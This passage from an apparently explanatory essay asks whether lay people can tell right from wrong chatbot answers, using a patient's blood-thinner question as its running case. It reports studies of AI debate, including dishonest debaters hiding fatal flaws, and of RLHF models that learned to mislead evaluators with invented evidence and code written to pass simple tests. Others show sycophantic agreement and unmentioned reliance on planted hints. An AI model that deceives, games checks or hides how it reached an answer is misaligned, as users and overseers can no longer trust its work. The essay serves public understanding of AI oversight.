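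An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and with only 92 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. The starting figures are low partly because Carro and colleagues deliberately picked unfamiliar topics, wrote plausible false statements, and balanced the groups so that roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. With the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This is a more reliable estimate of the effect of reading a debate, and 59% is clearly above chance.

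The rise from 41.3% is unlikely to have come from people guessing twice and drifting back towards 50%, because guessers would have switched equally often whether they started right or wrong. After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched, but only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer did. After consultancy, the rates were nearly equal, with 16 of 39 people abandoning a wrong answer and 18 of 41 abandoning a right one. Yet the consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest increase in any of the experiments where people judged alone. The two groups' final accuracies, however, differed by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with so few people.

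In the same study, Carro and colleagues also used several AI models as judges. Before reading any debate, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models each got between 85% and 93% of the questions right. Someone who had asked one of them would have done far better than the people who read a debate. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate is more useful where a model's record is poor or unknown, or where someone has a reason to make the model mislead people.

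A novice can't safely leave the judging to a chatbot either. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may have been due to chance.

### Counting several novices' votes

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several novices judge better than one. After participants had answered individually, the researchers sorted those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

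If each of three people is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

3p² − 2p³

With p at 59%, this gives about 63%, close to what the groups achieved after the debate. With p at 48%, it gives 47%, so voting makes a group slightly less accurate when its members are usually wrong. Three friends who start with the same popular misconception are therefore more likely to be wrong than one of them alone, unless the debate changes some of their minds first.

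Under the same formula's assumption, fifteen voters who were each right 59% of the time would together be right about 75% of the time. Real groups would probably do less well because everyone reads the same debate, so a weak case for the truth would mislead many of them at once.

When participants discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Confident answers were still more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate, 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61% of all answers.

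### How a debate can mislead its judge

Judges did best in the experiments that hid a story from them, and critics can object that this kind of ignorance is unusual. Anyone can understand a quotation from a science fiction story, and the software guaranteed that it was genuine. A patient may not understand a quotation about how the kidneys clear a drug, and nobody has checked it for her. Carro and colleagues didn't hide a text or verify quotations, and their judges gained much less. Their paper also cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate without hidden information didn't consistently beat answering directly. A defender of debate can reply that patients also lack plain facts, such as the guidance about a single tooth, and that a debater can point them to these facts. Debate will probably help patients much more with such facts than with pharmacology.

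The true answer may also be harder to defend. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models questions on which the true side needs the more complicated case. Suppose a treatment is safe only if ten separate conditions all hold, and the judge thinks each is as likely as not. If an honest debater has time to prove only six of them, the judge should still put the chance that all ten hold at (½)⁴, or about 6%. More rounds would let the debater prove the rest, if the judge is patient enough. Rhetoric can also favour the wrong side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies together moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

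Khan and colleagues partly address this, since their debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer. But their judges were AIs and the quotations were verified, so the result may not apply to a patient who can't verify anything.

A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw instead of defending it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate (*Debate Update*, audio version by BlueDot Narrated). They had no solution to this problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls these arguments "obfuscated" and defines them as having a flaw that neither debater could find with any practical amount of computing.

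An example adapted from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) shows how this can happen. Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. As evidence, she lists many ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Quick tests can prove that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob may know for certain that at least one of these claims is false. But he can't say which one without factoring the number, which could take longer than his lifetime. In the earlier dispute about counting primes, the judge could follow the argument down to a single number only because Bob always knew which half was wrong.

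Under the older rules, Alice could force a draw this way. In a newer proposal called prover–estimator debate, one debater breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability instead of having to name the false one. Its designers intend the scoring to make obfuscated arguments lose. This is a theoretical method for training AI systems, and a patient can't use it.

A patient can, however, give long arguments less weight. If an argument has 20 steps, each independently 97% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. She can ask for a shorter argument, and if neither side can supply one, she has a good reason to suspend judgement. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can show why.

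Judges may also favour what they already believe. Irving and colleagues worried that if one debater repeated a judge's false belief, no argument would change the judge's mind. The evidence is fairly reassuring. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. In the first group in the table above, people who began with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% right to 44%. They gained more than the others, but they had more room to improve and were still wrong more often than not. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, which helps only if the judges don't all share the same false belief.

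### What an ordinary user can copy

The patient can use several parts of this procedure. Before reading any arguments, she can write down which answer she favours and how sure she is, so that she notices if a fluent argument makes her more confident without giving her a new reason. She can then ask each side for its strongest objection to the other's answer, with a source for every factual claim, and look up the one or two claims that matter most to the dispute. If she starts to change her mind, she should let the losing side reply once more, because some of the errors in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped at that point. If she asks her sister and a neighbour, she should get their answers separately, before any discussion.

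Her doctor probably won't have time for three rounds of debate with a chatbot. But she can take the chatbot's best point to him or to a pharmacist, ask what is wrong with it, and give the chatbot the reply. This debate is short and uneven, and the doctor or pharmacist may not try very hard. It could still uncover a fact that settles the question, such as a second medicine that the chatbot didn't know she was taking.

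None of these experiments tested asking one chatbot to "argue both sides". Carro and colleagues used two copies of the same model, but each copy had its own instructions and its own side to defend, and had to answer its opponent's arguments. When a single reply makes both cases, nothing in the request pushes the model to expose the mistakes in either. The model may make the answer it already favours look stronger, or present the two as more evenly matched than they are. The patient would get closer to the tested design by opening two conversations, assigning one answer to each, and copying the arguments back and forth. The two copies would still share gaps in knowledge, so neither would be likely to challenge a mistake that both make.

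She should also be careful about rejecting an answer from a source with a good record because of a debate. Suppose a chatbot is right about 80% of questions like hers, the invented figure used earlier, so the odds in its favour are 4:1. She reads a debate and decides that the chatbot is wrong. If her verdicts are right 59% of the time, like those of Carro and colleagues' participants, this one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (59% divided by 41%). The odds drop to about 2.8:1, so the chatbot is still 74% likely to be right. If her verdicts were right 88% of the time, like those of judges with verified quotations, the ratio would be about 7 and the chatbot's chance of being right would fall to 35%. So she has much more reason to act on her verdict if she has looked up the passage that decided it.

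## Can a novice tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading it?

In a debate, an opponent helps the novice by pointing out mistakes. The patient on blood thinners usually has no such help. She reads one answer and forms an impression of whether it is sound. The four views differ on how well that impression indicates whether the answer is right. If right answers struck readers as sound ten times as often as wrong ones, finding an answer sound could raise the probability that it is right from 50% to 91%, and she would seldom need to ask about licences or track records. If Grundmann is right that such impressions don't correlate with the truth, she has to judge the source instead.

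### Medical answers that readers judged valid

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 questions from HealthTap, where registered doctors answer the public's medical questions. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the same questions, and four doctors from two Californian universities graded its answers for accuracy. The researchers used the combined grades to sort the answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). They then picked 30 answers from each group and 30 of the HealthTap doctors' own answers. The average answer length was similar across the three sets, at 40 to 47 words.

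One of the 150 questions was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor answered no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". A reader who knew nothing about lungs would probably find that answer sensible.

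About 300 people took part in three experiments. In one, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on several other qualities.

| | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Understood the answer | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 | 3.85 |
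| HealthTap doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 | 3.68 |

The gap between 95% and 87% could be due to chance. But Shekar and colleagues also showed the answers to another 100 people and told them, sometimes falsely, who had written each one. This group judged about 95%, 88% and 83% of the answers valid. So readers probably have a slight ability to tell GPT-3's better answers from its worse ones.

These percentages come from a preprint. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025. In its abstract, MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* describes the low-accuracy answers as performing "very similarly" to the doctors' and omits the preprint's suggestion that they might have done better.

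The odds rule shows that the readers' verdicts were a weak guide to accuracy. Of 100 GPT-3 answers, 56 would be accurate. Readers would judge about 53 of those valid, along with about 38 of the 44 inaccurate ones. A verdict of "valid" therefore raises the chance that an answer is accurate only from 56% to 58% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1). A verdict of "invalid" is more informative, because it lowers the chance to about 33%. But readers would reach that verdict on only 8 or 9 answers in 100, so they would accept most of the inaccurate ones.

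If the patient could judge answers as well as these readers, she would have good reason to call the pharmacist when an answer looked wrong, but little reason to skip the call when it looked right.

### How the doctors graded the answers

These calculations assume that the four doctors graded GPT-3's answers correctly. The doctors answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether all the information in an answer was accurate, and "maybe" covered information that was debatable or depended on the situation. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" went into the low-accuracy group, although no doctor had found a definite mistake in it. Some readers who called such answers valid may have been right.

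The four doctors also knew that they were grading a machine's answers. To test whether this affected their grades, Shekar and colleagues asked six other doctors to grade GPT-3's answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing which were which. Three of the original four then graded the HealthTap answers, knowing the source. Each answer could receive up to 9 points for accuracy.

| | GPT-3's answers | HealthTap doctors' answers |
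|---|---|---|
| Graders who didn't know the source | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Graders who knew the source | 7.0 | 8.1 |

Both panels gave the HealthTap doctors nearly the same score, so the informed graders weren't stricter about everything. Knowing that a machine had written an answer seems to have lowered its score by about a point. However, the two panels had different members, who may also have disagreed about the medicine.

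If the uninformed graders were closer to the truth, more than 56% of GPT-3's answers were accurate and the lay readers were less gullible than the study's title implies. But those graders could have missed mistakes because the answers read well. To find out which panel was right, someone would have to check the answers against guidelines or research rather than ask another doctor for an impression.

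The HealthTap doctors' low score with lay readers is easier to explain, because they were writing brief replies to strangers on a forum and some wrote carelessly. One reply about taping fingers has several spelling mistakes and is hard to follow. A patient's own doctor knows her history and can explain again if she looks puzzled, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to how people judge advice from their own doctors. The comparison between GPT-3's better and worse answers doesn't have this problem, because one system wrote both sets in much the same style.

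### Longer answers and surer wording

Steyvers and colleagues asked readers for probabilities, which let them express fainter doubts than a choice between "valid" and "invalid" allows. In their first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia.

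The readers' AUCs were 0.59 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance). The yes-or-no verdicts in Shekar and colleagues' study work out at about 0.54 on the same scale. Steyvers and colleagues also calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which the readers didn't see, and this had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it came across in the explanations.

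The readers were also overconfident. On the exam questions, their confidence differed from the models' accuracy by an average of 26 to 29 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues wanted questions spread evenly across the models' confidence levels, so they included unusually many hard ones. GPT-4o got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those the readers saw. Someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The mix of questions is less likely to explain the low AUCs, because it gave the readers plenty of doubtful answers to spot.

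A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. So a longer answer about her tablets should not make the patient trust a chatbot more.

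Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model's answers sounded, regardless of its actual confidence. Readers lowered their estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure" and raised them when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, the readers' AUCs were 0.65 to 0.69, and the readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy.

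This is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers simulated one by discarding the cases where the two didn't match, and they chose the boundaries between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" using the same data. Other boundaries gave a smaller improvement. For GPT-3.5, the readers' average AUC was 0.65 across all the boundaries tested, compared with 0.69 for the best ones and 0.59 in the first experiment.

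Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones didn't lead to better answers either. In the exam experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps someone who has another source to turn to, as the patient does if the pharmacy is open.

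It is unclear why the models' explanations sounded more certain than their internal numbers warranted. One possible cause is training on human raters' preferences. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that the order of writing may matter. The model in their experiments gave an answer first and then explained it. Because a language model continues the text it already has, it tends to produce reasons that fit that answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the order does matter in this way, a persuasive explanation written after the answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

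Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't show whether readers can spot the ones that remain. Those could well be harder to notice if the obvious mistakes disappeared first.

### A study in which readers did much better

Novices did much better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short conversations between a chatbot and someone with a common health problem. The chatbot's advice was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five. Participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of their judgements of accurate replies, but only 23% of their judgements of inaccurate ones.

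These participants were therefore about 3.3 times as likely to accept an accurate reply as an inaccurate one. Starting from the 56% used above, a reply that a participant accepted would have an 81% chance of being accurate. Their answers give an AUC of about 0.78, as high as the best of the models' own confidence scores in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

Results for the five inaccurate replies varied a great deal:

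| Problem | Rejected the advice | Neutral | Accepted the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

Some of these replies were crude. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write the conversations and told it to make some of the advice inaccurate. In the heartburn conversation, the chatbot advised ignoring the problem because heartburn "is never dangerous". A reader needs no medical training to distrust the word "never". The chatbot's reply about the headache, that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", sounds more sensible, and over a third of the participants accepted it. A chatbot trained to answer correctly, and not told to make mistakes, probably makes errors more like the headache advice.

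Denecke and Gabarron explain the variation differently. They think false reassurance is easier to spot when people know that a condition can be dangerous, as with chest pain, and harder with rashes or heartburn. Their figures don't fit this well. Participants were best at rejecting the bad advice on heartburn, and fewer than half rejected the bad advice on chest pain. Each problem had only one inaccurate reply, so the effect of the condition can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

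Participants may also have benefited from comparing replies. Each of them read three replies about every problem, two accurate and one inaccurate, in a fixed order that apparently put the inaccurate one second. The first reply about chest pain urged the user to call an ambulance, so participants could notice that the more relaxed advice on the next page contradicted it, and the survey let them go back and change their ratings. Shekar and colleagues' participants couldn't make such comparisons because they read ten answers to ten different questions. Noticing that two answers conflict is much easier than noticing that one of them is wrong. The patient can make the same comparison by asking a second source, though she must then decide which to believe.

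The questions were also easier. Most adults have heard something about chest pain and fevers, so these participants had some direct evidence to use. HealthTap users asked about things like the interaction of cannabis, two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker, which few lay readers could judge. The patient's question is in between, since she can follow part of the argument but can't weigh the risks.

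Another weakness of the survey is that no clinician checked the advice. Denecke and Gabarron judged the replies' accuracy themselves, using standard medical knowledge. Participants also reported what they would do in imaginary situations, and they might behave differently with a real sick child. Even so, the gap between 75% and 23% is too large to dismiss. Novices can probably recognise bad advice fairly often when the mistake is blunt and the subject is familiar.

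In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the chatbot's tone made little difference. Participants thought it sounded fairly confident whether the researchers had classed a reply as confident or tentative. But they rated all five inaccurate replies as less confident (3.9 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale) than any of the ten accurate ones (4.8 to 5.8). Participants may have first decided that the advice was bad and then heard it as less confident, in which case they weren't relying on tone to judge it.

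Disclaimers were no more dependable. The heartburn reply ended with a warning that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion, and the inaccurate rash reply had no warning. Nearly nine in ten participants said they would seek a second opinion after reading either reply. The advice itself probably made them cautious.

### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developer then adjusts the model until its answers score well with that program. If the raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the program probably won't lower the score for it, so an answer containing that mistake can still score well.

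In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short computer program. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to consult the passage and decide which answer was right. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. Both groups judged the models' work from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

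Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using ratings of similar arguments about passages and the other using users' general ratings of chatbots.

| | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
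| Programs | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | up by 18.3 points |

The models' work was hardly more accurate after the training, but evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one case, the evaluators' error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

Evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each task, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

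These percentages don't apply directly to today's chatbots, because the models were tiny by current standards and Wen and colleagues trained each one on a single task. The passages were also roughly 3,800 words long and take about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an answer properly in three minutes. The patient has more time, but she has no passage to check the answer against.

Developers now also train models with automatic scoring, which penalises a wrong answer however convincing it is. But such scoring suits mathematics better than advice about a patient's tablets, so human approval probably still influences that advice more than it influences mathematical answers. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore a reason for caution, even though the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown.

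The result also helps explain why reading is a weak test. People need effort and some knowledge to write a detailed explanation with specific evidence, so such an explanation used to be a fairly good sign that the answer was right. Once developers reward models for answers that look like that, the same features appear in right and wrong answers alike, and their likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

### A clear answer can end the search too early

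Nobody can investigate a question forever, so people need a way to decide when to stop. In "The Seductions of Clarity", Nguyen argues that they often stop when a subject feels clear, because they assume they have understood it. That feeling often comes with real understanding, but other people can produce it where there is none. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which offer one neat explanation for many confusing events, and institutions' use of simple scores to measure complicated things. Someone could hide a flaw in an explanation by making it feel clear early on, so that the audience stops looking before finding the flaw.

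A chatbot can learn to make a subject feel simple even if its developer never planned it. If raters prefer answers that do this, training on their ratings will produce more of them.

Shekar and colleagues' data support part of this argument. As the table above shows, participants said they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors', and the low-accuracy answers about as well as the high-accuracy ones. How well they understood an answer was therefore almost no guide to its accuracy. There is less evidence that clarity made them stop looking for more information. They were slightly less inclined to search further after a high-accuracy GPT-3 answer than after a doctor's (3.65 compared with 3.94 out of 5), but the difference could be due to chance.

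The chatbot's point that a bleeding gum is easier to treat than a clot may give the patient this feeling. It is a good reason, but it leaves out her kidneys, her other medicines and the number of teeth the dentist plans to remove, any of which could change the advice. If the matter suddenly seems simple, she could ask the chatbot which facts about her would reverse its answer, then check whether any apply.

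### An experiment with current models

To find out how well novices can judge today's chatbots, researchers could have several current models answer real questions from patients, without instructing any model to make mistakes. Specialists who didn't know which model had written an answer would check it against guidelines and research and mark it right, wrong or debatable. Keeping the debatable answers separate would avoid the doubt about Shekar and colleagues' low-accuracy group.

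The experiment would have to be large, because good models make few mistakes on ordinary questions. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the researchers would need about 2,000 questions to collect 100 wrong answers. They could use fewer questions by choosing hard ones, as Steyvers and colleagues did, but would then learn less about the mistakes people usually encounter.

Novices would read one answer to each question and estimate the probability that it was right. The researchers would randomly vary the length of the answers and whether the wording matched the model's confidence. Some participants would also see a second answer that contradicted the first. If only this group did well, that would suggest Denecke and Gabarron's participants succeeded mainly by comparing replies. Another group would have unlimited time and could look things up, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators may have failed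 mostly because they had to hurry.

An AUC below 0.6 for people reading a single answer would mean that the patient should rely almost entirely on what she knows about the source. An AUC near 0.8 would mean that she should also give substantial weight to her own judgment of the answer, though how much would depend on how often the model was right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and readers judge its answers as Shekar and colleagues' participants judged GPT-3's. Of the answers that readers thought were invalid, 88% would be right. The researchers should therefore report how often readers' suspicions were correct as well as how many of the wrong answers they caught.

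## How much does knowledge of the field help in spotting errors?

The patient could show the chatbot's advice to someone who knows more about medicine than she does, such as a pharmacist, a retired nurse or a nephew in his second year of medical school. How much their opinion helps depends on how many of a chatbot's mistakes people at each level of knowledge catch. Researchers have mostly studied one level at a time, using very different tasks.

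### What an expert stops at

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers from a NASA research centre each wrote twelve questions about their own papers, then thought aloud as they read AI answers. Mixtral 8x7B, an older and fairly small open model, wrote the answers using passages from the papers.

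One scientist asked what a diffractive optic is. According to the answer, it changes the direction and other properties of light "through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The scientist noticed that the list leaves out diffraction, the process by which a diffractive optic works. Most readers would miss the omission because all four listed processes are real and belong to optics. A very careful novice might have wondered why diffraction was missing, given the device's name.

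Experts can also compare an answer with cases they already know. In an earlier phase of the same project, one of the experts on the research team asked about "BVI noise". To a specialist, this means blade–vortex interaction, the sound a rotor blade makes when it meets swirling air left by another blade. The model interpreted this as "Boundary Value Problem", a real term from mathematics, and described the wrong kind of sound source. Its explanation was internally consistent, so a novice looking for contradictions wouldn't have found any.

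Missing information is even harder for a novice to notice. When an expert asked how a team had tested its microphones, the model correctly listed four kinds of measurement but left out the conditions under which the team made them. The experts thought this omission made the list misleading. A pharmacist would also object to advice about blood thinners that didn't mention the patient's kidneys, but a patient who didn't know that kidney function matters wouldn't notice the gap.

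Experience also teaches people which claims are usually wrong. A pharmacist who has often seen advice about warfarin applied to newer drugs would check the drug's name first. But people who know how language models fail have useful experience too. In the earlier phase, an AI developer and two of the experts separately labelled the problems in 68 answers. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 were shared, 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. Some of the difference is probably wording. In one case, though, the developer noticed that an answer lacked important details, while the expert also saw that it had muddled the order of the tests.

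### Experts against clever outsiders

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and other educated people comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a test for AI models made up of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the field, or were working towards one, wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field answered them and suggested improvements. Skilled people from other fields, whom the newsletter From the New World describes as doctoral candidates with an incentive to do well, then tried the questions with full access to the web.

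The experts got 65% right and the skilled non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%:

share known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

The non-experts had much more scientific training than ordinary novices, but neither that training nor the web helped them much. They also only had to choose between answers, which Levy thought might take less expertise than finding one. But the result overstates how much outsiders usually struggle, because the question writers tried to write questions that a web search couldn't answer. The patient's question is different, because professional bodies publish guidance on it that she may well find.

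AI models now outscore the experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest questions. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. In its *GPQA Diamond* ranking, last updated in September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%. The research group Epoch AI calls the test "clearly saturated" and argues that the old way of designing such tests, which relied on experts outperforming models, is obsolete.

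The human and machine scores aren't perfectly comparable. The experts' 65% comes from a larger set of questions, and Rein and colleagues chose the 198 questions partly because experts had answered them correctly. The experts would have scored higher on those questions alone, though probably still well below 96%. The questions have also been public since 2023, so some models may have been trained on them.

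If the scores are roughly right, an expert's own answer is now a poor check on a model's answer to this kind of question. Suppose a model gets 96% right, an expert gets 65% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, the model alone would be right on about 34 and the expert alone on about 3. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would lose about 13 right answers for each one gained.

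Experts can still oversee such a model, but their opinion alone isn't enough. They can look for a specific step that fails, repeat a calculation or run an experiment. The marking also becomes less reliable near the top of the scale. A score of 96.3% means that about seven of the 198 answers were marked wrong, and some of those could be due to mistakes in the answer key, which experts wrote.

### When doctors and lay readers rated the same answers

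GPQA tested whether people could find the right option, but a patient using a chatbot has to judge written advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same 30 questions from a Reddit forum where the public asks for medical advice. Five doctors and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

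The doctors saw clear differences between the models. They rated ChatGPT's answers as the most accurate and complete, the best at conveying a problem's urgency, and the least likely to cause harm. The lay readers gave all three models similarly favourable ratings. They even tended to find a ChatGPT answer harder to understand when the doctors had rated it as more accurate and complete.

The lay readers rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on and how trustworthy they seemed, but nobody asked them about accuracy. Their similar ratings therefore don't show that they couldn't see the differences the doctors saw, since three answers can be equally clear when one is medically better. Trustworthiness, the closest of their ratings to accuracy, did rise with the doctors' accuracy ratings for Gemini's answers. Afolabi and colleagues describe the two groups as "generally aligned", which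 seems generous given how little the lay ratings varied.

The groups were also small. The lay readers averaged about 25 years old, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. The doctors were mostly still in specialist training, and they agreed with one another only moderately. The researchers limited the length of Claude's answers but not the others', which may have lowered its ratings for completeness.

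The doctors flagged an invented fact in only one of their 450 ratings, so they were mostly distinguishing good answers from better ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many serious errors a doctor would catch. It does suggest that the patient would learn something from a doctor's comparison of two chatbots that she probably couldn't learn from her own.

### People who know part of the field

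Many people who ask chatbots for help are neither experts nor complete novices. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) studied ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from a popular forum and found that 52% of the answers contained wrong information. Twelve programmers who compared some of these answers with human ones overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time.

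These programmers could read the code, so they had much more direct evidence than the patient has. They missed more mistakes when spotting them required running the code or consulting the documentation, so knowing how to check an answer doesn't mean that someone will check it. ChatGPT has improved enormously since then, and the 52% can't be used to judge today's models. The 39% may have changed as well, since the remaining errors are probably less obvious.

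Some knowledge of the field seems to help people get more out of an AI model. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) followed 36 students, from computer scientists to business students, through a graduate course in data analysis where everyone could use Google's Gemini assistant. Students with more technical experience did better than the others on homework, when they had plenty of time, but not in class, when they had about 15 minutes for each task. The students' own ratings of their familiarity with AI and their communication skills didn't predict success.

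This evidence about spotting errors is indirect, because Ma and colleagues graded the finished homework. The experienced students may have caught more of Gemini's mistakes, or they may have made better requests. The result for short tasks suggests knowledge is most useful to someone who has time to apply it.

Partial knowledge can also create a problem that complete novices don't have. Someone who knows a little may form a wrong theory and mention it to a chatbot, which may agree. This excessive agreement is a form of sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured its effects by asking 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each program trained a model to sort data into two groups and contained four planted errors. The students used a chatbot that agreed with their misconceptions for one program and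 a chatbot that corrected them for the other.

Bo and colleagues scored each repaired model on new data, using a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

share of improvement = (student's score − starting score) ÷ (best score − starting score)

On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one. The 4.8% was not clearly different from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, but the gap between the averages is very unlikely to be due to chance.

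Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the two chatbots that had anything to do with agreement. Another 5 noticed something else, such as the tone, and 12 noticed no difference. Students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the agreement. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When something went wrong with the agreeing chatbot, some blamed the way they had asked their questions. One student was correctly told that his model had a fault, but he still believed it didn't and gave the chatbot a lower rating for reliability.

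The correcting chatbot had an advantage over ordinary ones because a separate program, which had information about the planted errors, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The agreeing chatbot was also designed to be extreme, and the experiment tested agreement rather than praise. So the 44-point gap is not an estimate of the harm done by everyday sycophancy.

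A hint can still easily steer ordinary chatbots to a wrong answer. In another part of Afolabi and colleagues' study, the three models answered 100 medical exam questions with 86% to 92% accuracy. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct one, accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor who read only the explanation often could not have known where the answer came from.

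A user's tentative opinion is a weaker cue than an explicit hint, but the patient can easily avoid giving either. In pilot tests, Bo and colleagues found that the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions, because such questions gave a chatbot little to agree with. She should therefore ask what to do about her tablets before the extraction, without adding that she thinks she should stop taking them. This advice matters more for her nephew, who is more likely to have a theory about the answer.

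### What experts miss

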